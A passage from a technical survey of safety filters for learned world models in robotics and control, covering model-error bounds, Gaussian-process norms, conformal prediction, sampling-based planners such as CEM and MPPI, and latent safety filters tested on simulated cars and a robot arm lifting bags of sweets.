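| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 66 |

If each step can multiply an existing error by L = 1.5, a model that is accurate to one percent per step gives no useful guarantee about the state 20 steps ahead. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds w/(1 − L), where w is the largest error the model adds in one step. For w = 0.01 and L = 0.9, that limit is 0.1. This is why predictive filters correct deviations while they follow a plan. Real errors often partly cancel, so the actual error is usually smaller than the formula gives, but a robust guarantee has to cover the worst case. A filter that looks only one step ahead has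 the same problem, because computing its safe set involves applying the model over many steps.

All of these numbers depend on w, so the engineer needs a reason to believe a particular value.

### Fixed sets and learned corrections

The simplest way to bound w is for the engineer to choose a fixed set D of possible disturbances by judgement. A single measurement outside D shows that the set is too small, but no amount of data can prove that it is large enough, so cautious engineers choose a large one. Wabersich and colleagues warn that such sets often greatly overstate the error and make the filter too conservative.

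Learning can shrink the set of possible model errors. Wabersich and colleagues divide the true dynamics into a physics model, a correction fitted to data and a residual error. Suppose the engineer's range for the brakes is 6 to 8 m/s², and a learned correction estimates today's value at 7 m/s² with a residual error of at most 0.3. The car can then plan for 6.7 m/s² and needs 30 m to stop instead of 33. The guarantee now depends on the bound of 0.3, which the engineer has to justify.

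Some designs do not bound the residual. Instead, the engineer scales down the permitted sets of states and actions by a factor such as 0.9 and tunes the factor by hand until the machine stays within its real limits. This approach, which Wabersich and colleagues note is common in practice, provides only empirical assurance.

Measuring the residual is also hard because sensors usually measure the state and not its rate of change. If a speed sensor can be off by 0.05 m/s, two readings taken 0.1 s apart can misstate the deceleration by 1 m/s². Smoothing the readings first removes much of this noise, but it also removes brief real events. On data from a Segway, Wabersich and colleagues found that differencing the raw readings accumulated nearly twice the error of a well-smoothed estimate. They conclude that in most real settings an engineer can't learn a system completely, so the filter has to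 tolerate some learning error.

### Limits on how fast things change

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change, so a measurement under one condition also bounds the quantity under nearby conditions. Suppose a test at 10 °C measures maximum braking of 7 m/s², the measurement is off by at most 0.2 m/s², and maximum braking changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per degree. At a temperature d degrees away, the brakes can deliver at least 7 − 0.2 − 0.1d m/s². If a filter needs 6 m/s², the brakes are sufficient down to 2 °C. This conclusion is certain, not just probable, if both limits are correct.

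A second test, at 3 °C, measures 6.9 m/s² and extends the range down to −4 °C. But below freezing the road may ice over, and braking may fall to 2 m/s² within a degree or two. The assumed limit on how fast braking changes with temperature is then far too low, even though both tests are consistent with it. Data can only rule out Lipschitz constants that are too small, so a constant that fits every measurement may still be too small.

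*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) adds that estimating the constant from data does not suit hard safety requirements, because the estimate requires trials that must already be safe. It still recommends Lipschitz constants because engineers can interpret them. A shorter version for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests deriving the constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. That is feasible for brakes, but the coordinates of a latent state have no physical meaning from which to derive a limit.

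### Gaussian-process bands and the unknown norm

The Gaussian-process tubes of Koller and colleagues rely on the unknown function lying within β standard deviations of its estimate everywhere. β is the sum of two terms. Engineers can usually bound the first term, which depends on the noise, the data and the required confidence. The second is the norm of the unknown function, which measures the function's size and roughness.

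The norm depends on the kernel, which fixes how strongly the function's values at nearby points are related. In the simplest case, the function is a sum of smooth bumps in the shape of the kernel. A single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Adding a second bump of height 4 far away raises the norm to √(3² + 4²) = 5. Suppose all the data come from around the first bump. The fitted function then has a norm of at most about 3, whether the second bump has height 4 or 400. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) states the general rule that the norm of the fit never exceeds the true norm. The data therefore provide only a lower bound on the true norm, not the upper bound that a safety guarantee needs.

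Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the norm is wrong or missing. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings by trying only those that its Gaussian process predicts to be safe. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. With β = 2 and data covering only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band, the band failed to contain the true function in 27 percent of data sets on average, and the rate varied widely between functions.

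They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. Both times they computed β from a norm, they set the permitted failure rate to 1 percent, or about 100 unsafe runs.

| How the algorithm obtained β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed from the true norm | 0 |
| Computed from a norm of 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |

The guarantee held when the norm was correct, and the zero failure rate suggests that it was conservative. When the norm was too low, the algorithm was unsafe 13 times as often as its stated limit allowed. Choosing a huge norm as a precaution doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty band can become so wide that the algorithm finds nothing safe to try. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what counts as a huge norm in a given application. They know of no way to derive an upper bound on the norm from realistic engineering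 knowledge, except in trivial cases.

Another common shortcut is to choose β so that the band holds with, say, 95 percent probability at each point. Wabersich and colleagues note that this does not ensure the band holds over the whole function. A filter that checks a whole plan needs the band to hold at every point in the plan at once. If the errors at 20 points were independent, all 20 would lie within the band only 36 percent of the time.

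Researchers have since tried to estimate the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers it from how quickly the error of the fit shrinks as data points are added. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. It also argues that a Lipschitz constant, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues prefer, is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Any such estimate needs some assumption about the function where there are no data. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) says that the effect of data on the worst-case model error is impossible to estimate in general, and assumes a known bound on the norm. In August 2026, *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026)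 still listed tighter certified bounds on the norm as an open problem.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Filters with neural-network models often use the spread between several networks' predictions in place of an error bound. This assumes that the predictions differ wherever they are wrong. But the networks are trained on the same data, so they can all make the same error. If the training data include braking only on dry roads and the state doesn't include road wetness, five networks will all predict the dry-road deceleration of 8 m/s² in the rain. An engineer can check on held-out data whether the spread rises with error, but only for the conditions in those data.

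For models that predict physical quantities such as joint angles, there is fairly good evidence that long predictions tend to become erratic when they go wrong, and that the networks disagree more and more. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether the same holds for latent states. They trained the recurrent state-space model from the Dreamer learning systems, a widely used type of world model, on four simulated tasks. They added five networks that each predict the next latent state, and compared 50-step predictions with what the simulator did under the same actions.

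Disagreement among the networks was informative about single steps but not about the error that built up over a long prediction. When a prediction started in an unfamiliar state, the model tended to drift back towards latent states common in training. The networks agree about such states, so the measured uncertainty fell even as the prediction moved further from the truth. If the familiar states were also successful ones, the model predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding, because they judged it from two-dimensional plots, and they tested only this type of world model. Still, a planner that rejects plans with high disagreement could accept a plan whose prediction has drifted, because its later steps look the most certain.

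### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an error bound from past errors alone, without a norm, a Lipschitz constant or a theory of the network. For example, an engineer who has recorded 99 prediction errors and wants a bound that holds 95 percent of the time takes the 95th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than this bound.

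The argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Errors from separate stops on similar roads may be close to exchangeable, but errors from successive moments of one drive are not, because each state depends on the one before. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) gives this dependence as the reason the standard method does not suit trajectories.

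One remedy is to treat each run as one data point and calibrate on a summary of its errors, such as the largest. The recorded runs must then be exchangeable with future runs. An engineer can test whether the recorded runs resemble one another, but not whether future runs will resemble them. The filter itself can break exchangeability, because calibration runs collected without it may contain no emergency manoeuvres, and the model's errors during such manoeuvres may be larger than any in the record.

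### Adjusting the bound while the machine runs

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the exchangeability condition. It adjusts the error bound after each step according to whether the last error exceeded it. The designer chooses a target miss rate α and a step size λ. The method also keeps a working rate α(t), which starts at α, and sets the bound so that a share α(t) of past errors lie above it. After each step it updates

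α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the bound, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when there is one miss for every four successes, which is the target of 20 percent.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

number of misses / T = α + (α(1) − α(T+1))/(λT).

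The working rate stays within a limited range. If it falls to zero or below, the method makes the bound infinite, so a miss is impossible and the rate rises. If it reaches 1, the method makes every step a miss, and the rate falls. The last term is therefore at most (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT) in absolute value and goes to zero as T grows.

This argument uses no property of the data, so it holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an opponent has chosen. For the same reason, it guarantees little about any particular step. A useless method that set an infinite bound on 80 percent of steps and a bound no error could satisfy on the rest would also have a miss rate of 20 percent. Misses can also be consecutive. Starting from a working rate of 0.2, the method may miss five times in a row before it makes the bound infinite. At ten decisions per second and 20 m/s, the car covers 10 m in that time.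 For the car with the wrong brakes, the method would detect nothing before the filter intervened, because the model makes no errors while the car coasts.

### Two adaptive filters for world models

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, apply the method to a filter that works on latent states. At each step they measure the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and hands control to a safety policy if that value is too low.

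Cao and Bansal cap the radius, because an infinite radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing real and would therefore be useless. They calibrate the cap on whole runs. For each calibration run, they find the error that only a share α_traj of its steps exceed. They then set the cap high enough to cover this value in all but a share α_cal of these runs. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − α_cal, no more than a share α_traj of its errors exceed the cap.

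Their Theorem 1 combines the two parts. An error exceeds the capped radius only if it exceeds the adaptive radius or the cap, so the shares add up. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT).

In their simulated robot-arm task, they used α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and α_cal = 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, the theorem guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the error exceeds the radius on at most 47 percent of steps (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47). The 0.17 term is larger than necessary because the formula covers deviations from the target in both directions. Excess misses can push the working rate only from 0.2 to just below zero, and counting that direction alone reduces the term to 0.05 and the total to 35 percent. Over very long runs, both bounds approach 30 percent. Actual misses may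 be much rarer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The cap also brings back the exchangeability condition that the adaptive method had removed. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that filtering can violate this condition if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Their error measure is also limited because it compares the outputs of two learned components. If the world model predicts an upright vase and the encoder represents a tilting vase as upright, the measured error is small.

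Huriot and colleagues' filter, ACoFi, adapts a different quantity, the threshold that the task policy's actions have to pass. Once the next observation arrives, the filter calculates a target value and compares it with the safety value that a network had assigned to the action. If the network's estimate was too optimistic, the filter raises the threshold. Their theorem states that, in the long run, the filter's lower bound on the next safety value holds on at least a fraction 1 − α of steps. The task policy's actions therefore lead to a safety value below the designer's threshold on at most a fraction α of all steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer.

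Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. The theorem uses the learned safety value, and they do not certify that the fallback policy is safe. The learned value can be low when failure is avoidable, or high when the machine is unsafe. The same network produces the estimate and part of the target value, so the two can match while both are wrong. Cao and Bansal report such a case in a simulation where a car entered a slippery zone and ACoFi's measured error stayed at zero for several steps.

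### From prediction errors to failures

A bound on prediction errors becomes a bound on failures only under further conditions. Wabersich and colleagues give the standard argument. Suppose that, with probability at least p, the model's errors lie within the stated bounds for all permitted states and actions at once. Suppose also that the filter keeps the machine safe against every error within those bounds. Then

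P(safe) ≥ P(safe, given that all errors are within bounds) × P(all errors are within bounds) ≥ 1 × p.

The probability that the system stays safe is at least the product of two factors: the probability that it stays safe given that the model-error bound holds, and the probability that the bound holds. The first factor is 1 because the filter is robust to any error within the bound, which requires a safe set or fallback plan that is valid for the real machine. The second factor requires a bound that holds for all relevant states and inputs simultaneously. A Gaussian process provides such a bound if the assumed limit on the RKHS norm of the unknown dynamics is correct. A 95 percent chance that the bound holds at each separate step is not sufficient, and neither is a bound on the long-run miss rate.

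A miss rate can be much higher or much lower than the failure rate. On an empty road, the car could mispredict its speed at every step without hitting anything. On a 100-step drive that ends at a wall, one wrong prediction of whether the car can still stop is enough to cause a crash. That drive has a miss rate of 1 percent, far below the 47 percent that Cao and Bansal's theorem allows. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee.

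Some theorems limit only the average frequency of failures. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and prove a link between their shield's prediction errors and the long-run average cost. If the limit on that average is 0.01, a robot that makes ten decisions per second may be unsafe for one step every ten seconds on average. Such a limit is too weak when the first unsafe step is a crash, as it is for a car heading at a wall.

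## Approximate solvers and sampling-based planners

Even if a model's errors stay within their bound, a predictive controller protects the machine only if its solver finds a plan that satisfies the constraints. When the model is a neural network, the solver can fail to find such a plan even though one exists, or return a plan that breaks the constraints. A more thorough search can make things worse, because it tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

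### Where a downhill search gets stuck

A planning problem is convex if its cost is bowl-shaped and any weighted average of two admissible plans is also admissible. With a linear model, a suitable quadratic cost and linear limits, the problem is convex, so a solver that keeps moving downhill either reaches the best plan or proves that no admissible plan exists. A neural network makes the predicted states depend nonlinearly on the actions, so the plan halfway between two admissible ones may break the constraints. Obstacles have the same effect even with a linear model, since a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths can run into it.

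Suppose a car 1.8 m wide has to get past a row of parked vehicles, with a 1.5 m gap on the left and a 3 m gap on the right. A solver that starts from a plan through the left gap can settle on a path through the centre of that gap, where the car overlaps the vehicle on each side by 15 cm. No small sideways shift reduces the total overlap, so the solver stops without finding an admissible plan, although the right gap is wide enough.

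*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses a local solver of this kind. The solver replaces the networks with linear approximations around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new plan. Slack variables keep each convex problem solvable by allowing intermediate plans to violate the safety constraint. The solver stops once its steps are small, or after at most 40 rounds.

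The planner certifies a plan if the plan satisfies the safety constraint in the model and no small change would improve it to first order. Otherwise, the solver has either converged to a plan that still violates the constraint or run out of rounds and returned the last plan it accepted. Neither outcome proves that no admissible plan exists.

Younger tested the planner on two simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals without touching hazards. When the solver started from a small sampled plan, it had fewer violations than sampling planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same computing time, though the difference was not statistically significant. Without a sampled start, the solver was much less safe. Certification shows that a plan is safe in the learned model, but Younger does not claim that the plan is safe in the real environment.

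### Keeping an earlier plan

A solver that may stop before it finishes needs a safe plan to return. The standard approach comes from *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999), which proved that, under mild conditions, a controller can bring a system to its target without ever finding an optimal plan. Each new plan only has to satisfy the constraints and have a sufficiently lower objective value than the previous one.

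In practice, the controller starts each search from the shifted plan used in the proof of recursive feasibility, and switches to another plan only if that plan is admissible and its objective value is no higher. If the conditions of that proof hold, the solver can then stop at any time and still have an admissible plan.

Younger's planner also reuses its last plan, but it has no terminal set and extends the plan by repeating the last action. This works if the plan ends with the car braking, but if it ends with the car coasting towards the wall, the extra step may take the car past the last point where it can stop. The planner also compares plans by a penalised cost, so a plan with a high enough predicted reward could replace an admissible one even if it violates the constraint.

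### The cross-entropy method

Most planners for learned world models avoid gradients and search by trial and error inside the model. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is the most common. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) lists its steps:

1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences, described by a mean and a spread.
2. Draw a number of sequences from it, and use the world model to predict where each one leads.
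3. Compute the cost of each sequence and keep those with the lowest cost, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the mean as the plan.

The planner that *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 30, and runs 30 rounds, so each search evaluates 9,000 imagined plans.

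The search narrows quickly. For a plan with a single action whose cost falls steadily in one direction, the best tenth of the first samples lie on average 1.75 standard deviations in that direction, and their standard deviation is 41 percent of the original. Later rounds take smaller and smaller steps, so on average the search moves no more than about three of the original standard deviations from where it started. It will usually miss an admissible plan farther away than that.

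CEM can handle a constraint by rejecting the samples that violate it or by adding a penalty to their cost. Rejection works only if some samples are admissible. If one sampled plan in 1,000 is admissible, the chance that 512 samples include none is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60 percent. Reducing this to 1 percent takes about 4,600 samples. Admissible samples become rarer as plans get longer. If a random action keeps the machine within its limits 80 percent of the time, independently at each step, about one plan in 1,000 stays within them for 31 steps and about one in a million for 62.

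Longer horizons also make it harder to reach the goal. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports that CEM's success rate on a task of pushing an object over a long distance fell from 61.4 percent at the shortest horizon to 2.8 percent at the longest.

### Averaging in MPPI

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) blends all its samples instead of keeping only the best ones. Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, describe the standard version. The planner adds random noise to the actions of its previous plan to obtain K candidates, and simulates each one. A candidate with cost J gets a weight proportional to

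exp(−J/λ),

where λ, the temperature, determines how strongly the planner favours cheap candidates. With λ = 1, three candidates with costs of 3, 4 and 8 get weights of 73, 27 and 0.5 percent. The planner adds the weighted average of the noise to its previous plan and carries out the first action.

This average can be unsafe even if every candidate is safe. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle 2 m wide. Two candidates pass its centre, one 2 m to the left and the other 2 m to the right. If they have equal costs, their average goes into the obstacle. If the left path's cost is lower by λ/2, the weights are 62 and 38 percent and the average path runs 0.5 m left of the centre, which still hits the obstacle. CEM has the same weakness because it returns the mean of its distribution.

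Penalties can also have no effect on the weights. If every candidate hits an obstacle and gets the same penalty of 10,000, the penalty cancels when the planner normalises the weights, so the result is the same as if there were no obstacle. Giving violating candidates zero weight doesn't help in this case either, because every weight is zero and, as Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Shield*, the average is undefined.

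### Collisions with an exact model

In *DualGuard MPPI*, Borquez, Raus and colleagues (2025) measured how often such planners crash when their model is correct. A simulated car moved through a 10 m square containing 40 round obstacles and had 20 seconds to reach a goal. Its speed was fixed at 2 m/s, so it could steer but not brake. The model has only three state variables, so the researchers could compute the maximal safe set on a grid. They ran each planner on the same 100 pairs of starting points and goals. The table shows collisions first, then runs that timed out.

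| How MPPI handled obstacles | 1,000 samples | 250 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside obstacles | 50 / 1 | 69 / 0 | 89 / 0 |
| Penalty outside the safe set | 7 / 21 | 27 / 15 | 36 / 21 |
| Penalty inside obstacles, filter on the executed action | 0 / 20 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 30 |
| Filter on every sampled action and on the executed action | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 |

With 1,000 samples, the planner had 50 collisions when it penalised only the collisions themselves, and 7 when it also penalised states from which a collision was unavoidable. In one run with the simpler penalty, the planner drove the car into a corner it could not escape. Even with the broader penalty, the planner failed more often when it used fewer samples.

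Filtering the planner's output prevented every collision, but the car often failed to reach its goal because the filter kept changing the planner's actions. Borquez and colleagues solved this by also filtering the actions inside each simulated run. Every run is then safe, so the planner can use all of them to look for a fast route. Its output still needs filtering, because the average of the runs may be unsafe.

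In a second simulation, a drone with random errors in its actions collided in 86 of 100 runs with the obstacle penalty and in 70 with the safe-set penalty. Both filtered versions again had no collisions. Some of the collisions are due to the choice of weight, because the penalties were weak. Entering a forbidden state added 10 to the objective, while moving from 5 m to 4 m from the goal reduced it by 180. On a physical model car, both penalty-only planners left the track at a tight bend. Filtering inside the simulated runs raised computing time from about 1.8 to 2.5 ms per decision, well within the 20 ms available.

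### Making more samples safe

A planner can also shift its sampling distribution so that fewer samples violate the constraints. *CoRL-MPPI* (2025) does this for groups of robots that must avoid each other. It expresses collision avoidance as linear limits on the actions, then moves the distribution as little as possible to satisfy them with a chosen probability. For example, if an action must stay below 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a 99 percent probability requires a mean of at most 0.53. Because the limits are linear, averaging samples that satisfy them gives an action that also does. The planner therefore avoids averaging left and right paths into one that hits the obstacle, but it must keep the mean action some distance from the limit.

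*BC-MPPI* (2025) instead trains a network to estimate whether a candidate satisfies the constraints and how uncertain that estimate is. The planner gives less weight to risky or uncertain candidates, so the constraints are still soft.

Other versions of MPPI use control barrier functions. *BR-MPPI* (2025) describes Shield-MPPI, which penalises violations of the barrier condition during sampling and then tries to correct the resulting action. In the drone simulation of Borquez and colleagues, the drone still collided in 21 of 100 runs with Shield-MPPI. Coker and Cui apply a barrier filter to both the sampled actions and the executed one, and Borquez and colleagues do the same with a filter based on the safety value function.

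An earlier method, GS-MPPI, also filters each sample but merges all barriers into one smooth function. Where two barriers are equal, this smoothing lowers the result by ln 2/ρ, where ρ sets how sharp the approximation is. In Coker and Cui's example of a narrow passage between two obstacles, the barriers reach at most 0.40, but with ρ = 1.5 the smoothing subtracts 0.46. The filter therefore treats the passage as closed, however many samples are drawn. To avoid this, Coker and Cui enforce the condition for each nearby barrier separately. Their proof assumes that the dynamics are known, that the conditions are enforced continuously, and that some action satisfies all of them at once.

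### How a search selects for model error

A learned model can be unbiased for a typical plan and still badly overrate the plan that the search selects, because a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one whose error raises its score. If 1,000 plans are equally good and their scores have independent, zero-mean, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the plan with the best score is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The figure is 1.5 with ten plans and 4.9 with a million.

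The same applies to safety constraints. Suppose all 1,000 plans would take a car 1 m past a wall, and the model's error in predicting the final position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A plan looks safe if the model predicts that the car will stop at least 1 m short of its true final position. This is an error of two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. The model therefore classifies almost 98 percent of the plans correctly, but about 23 unsafe plans appear safe, and a planner that rejects all the others will choose one of them. Similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 samples contain fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a mistake. But CEM can make the problem worse, because it concentrates each new round of samples around the previous winners.

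Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning saw this effect before current world models existed. In a 2019 experiment by Rinu Boney and colleagues, a plan's true return fell as the search continued, while its predicted return stayed high.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how further optimization affects the success of plans made from images with a learned world model. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. They ran the cross-entropy method (CEM) with the DINO-WM world model on 148 problems and tested the current plan in the simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after round 30 failed on 64 of the 122 problems that had been solved in at least one round.

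The search becomes less reliable as the remaining candidates become more alike. At round 10, on average 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At round 20, only 44 percent did, so model error accounted for more than half of one plan's apparent advantage over another. The predicted cost was almost useless for distinguishing plans that had stopped working from those that still worked.

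Much of the trouble on Wall came from faulty training data, in which the stored positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. The search exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. The table compares several remedies by the success of the final plan.

| Remedy on Wall | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limiting actions to the range of the training data | 52% |
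| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalising disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Retraining on positions corrected with the simulator | 82% |

The round-trip check trains a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. It adds at most 3.1 percent to planning time. The check helps mainly when the search selects bad plans. On one task that CEM alone always solved, adding the check reduced success to 92 percent.

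Faulty data do not explain every case. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including MPPI. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. Replanning can hide these failures, but it cannot help if the first plan has already caused a crash. On the Wall task, CEM solved 88 percent of the problems when each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could make a second plan.

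Other planners fail because they search too little. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tested an improved version of CEM on 96 problems and traced 19 of its 25 failures with DINO-WM, and 14 of its 18 failures with another world model, to the search. An engineer therefore can't choose a safe amount of search without testing the plans outside the model.

### What current world-model planners enforce

Most of these planners have no safety constraint. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes one of the existing systems closest to his proposal. A world model trained on about 62 hours of robot video controls arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. CEM searches for actions whose predicted image representation is closest to that of a goal image. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent.

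The planner's only hard constraint limits each movement to about 13 cm, because the model's training data contains few larger ones. This constrains actions but does not rule out any state. If a glass stands between the arm and its goal, the planner has no separate penalty for knocking it over.

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a world model with an auxiliary part that can predict geometric properties in environments with clear rules. The planner can use these predictions to add something like a guardrail cost to its goal-distance objective. This term would still be a penalty rather than a hard constraint. SafeDreamer, another world-model planner, combines a constrained form of CEM with adaptively weighted penalties. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a plan that satisfies a learned cost condition may still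 cause harm, because the model may have predicted the cost wrongly or the designer may have left out a hazard.

Kim and colleagues add explicit physical constraints to a planner that parks simulated vehicles using camera images. One network translates the predicted latent states into the vehicle's motion, and another marks unsafe areas in the current image. Conformal prediction supplies a tube around the predicted motion, and a shield keeps only the part of a plan from which the vehicle can still stop safely. The shield checks each candidate plan and then the final averaged plan. For a tractor with a trailer, it reduced the share of unsafe runs from 34.4 percent to zero and raised the success rate from 60.4 to 82.3 percent. No violations occurred in 288 trials across all tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

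Kim and colleagues note that their probability guarantee does not hold for all candidates at once. If each tube has a 95 percent chance of containing the true motion, the true motion will leave the tube for about 50 of 1,000 candidates. The planner may favour these candidates if the prediction errors also make them look like shortcuts.

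## Learned filters outside their training data

Engineers can train a safety filter entirely inside a world model, so the robot doesn't have to fail physically during training. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed these latent safety filters for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to write as equations, such as a spill. Errors in the world model carry over to the filter. It can fail when a hazard is missing from the training data, when the robot moves differently than it did in training, or when the camera images are wrong. A detector that catches one of these problems can miss another completely.

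### Training on predicted states

People label recorded images, and a classifier trained on the labeled images supplies the margin function, as in Nakamura's later barrier filter for the bag of sweets. Reinforcement learning then estimates the safety value function V, using the world model in place of the robot. For one simulated task, each practice run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 predicted steps, because longer runs might have drifted too far from the data.

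At run time, a learned safety policy takes over if the world model predicts that the proposed action would bring V to or below a small threshold.

The classifier recognises a failure only once it is visible, but V can become negative earlier. In one simulated run, a robot arm pushed two blocks hard enough to topple them. The classifier flagged the images at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

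Nakamura and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that drives at a fixed 1 m/s, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the true safe set on a grid. They picked 250 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle. The learned safety policy, which used only images and the car's heading, succeeded from 240 of them. A policy that learned from the true state and equations of motion succeeded from 246.

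On a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent over 50 starting positions, a difference that could be due to chance. A second test used a physical arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,300 runs, including 150 with spills. One task policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A better policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

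### New colours and new bags

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a motion known to cause spills, using bags that were not in the training data. The filter still prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of them, it started to override the motion before the sweets fell, but too late to prevent the spill.

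Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder, a network pre-trained on other images, represents the bags similarly. The transition model, which predicts the next latent state in the world model, had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. The filter therefore still worked when only an object's appearance changed, but it failed on a familiar-looking object with new dynamics.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When the toy car's training data contained no right turns, the filter labelled states unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. If the data instead lack a hazard, the filter makes the more dangerous error of labelling unsafe states safe.

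### A car that jumps to safety

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a toy car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training data contained no runs of the car entering the rectangle. When they used the world model to predict such a run, it produced images in which the car suddenly jumped out of the rectangle to a safe place.

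A value function that learns from such predictions will label driving into the rectangle as safe. The jump resembles the drift that Berger and colleagues observed in *Biased Dreams*, where long predictions return to latent states common in training. Cao and Bansal cite Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models Is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) as part of other researchers' efforts to prevent such errors in the world model itself.

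After the jump, the predicted state looks ordinary, so a detector that examines only that state can miss the error. Seo and colleagues measured this in a second version of the task, where the car had to stay within a band and the data contained no failures. When the detector measured only how unusual each latent state was, the resulting filter labelled 44 percent of unsafe states as safe. This fell to 12 percent when the detector also took the action into account, and to 5 percent with the ensemble method they recommend.

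### Treating disagreement as failure

That method is called UNISafe. It adds five or ten small networks to the world model. Each network predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread that represents random noise. The uncertainty score for an action is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes most of the effect of noise, which more data could not reduce.

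For two networks that predict a single variable with the same noise σ and with means a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

u = −ln[(1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²)))/2].

With Δ = 2 and σ = 1, the score is 0.38. With σ = 4, it falls to 0.03, because a difference of 2 is small compared with the noise. If both networks make the same prediction, Δ and the score are zero, even if that prediction is wrong.

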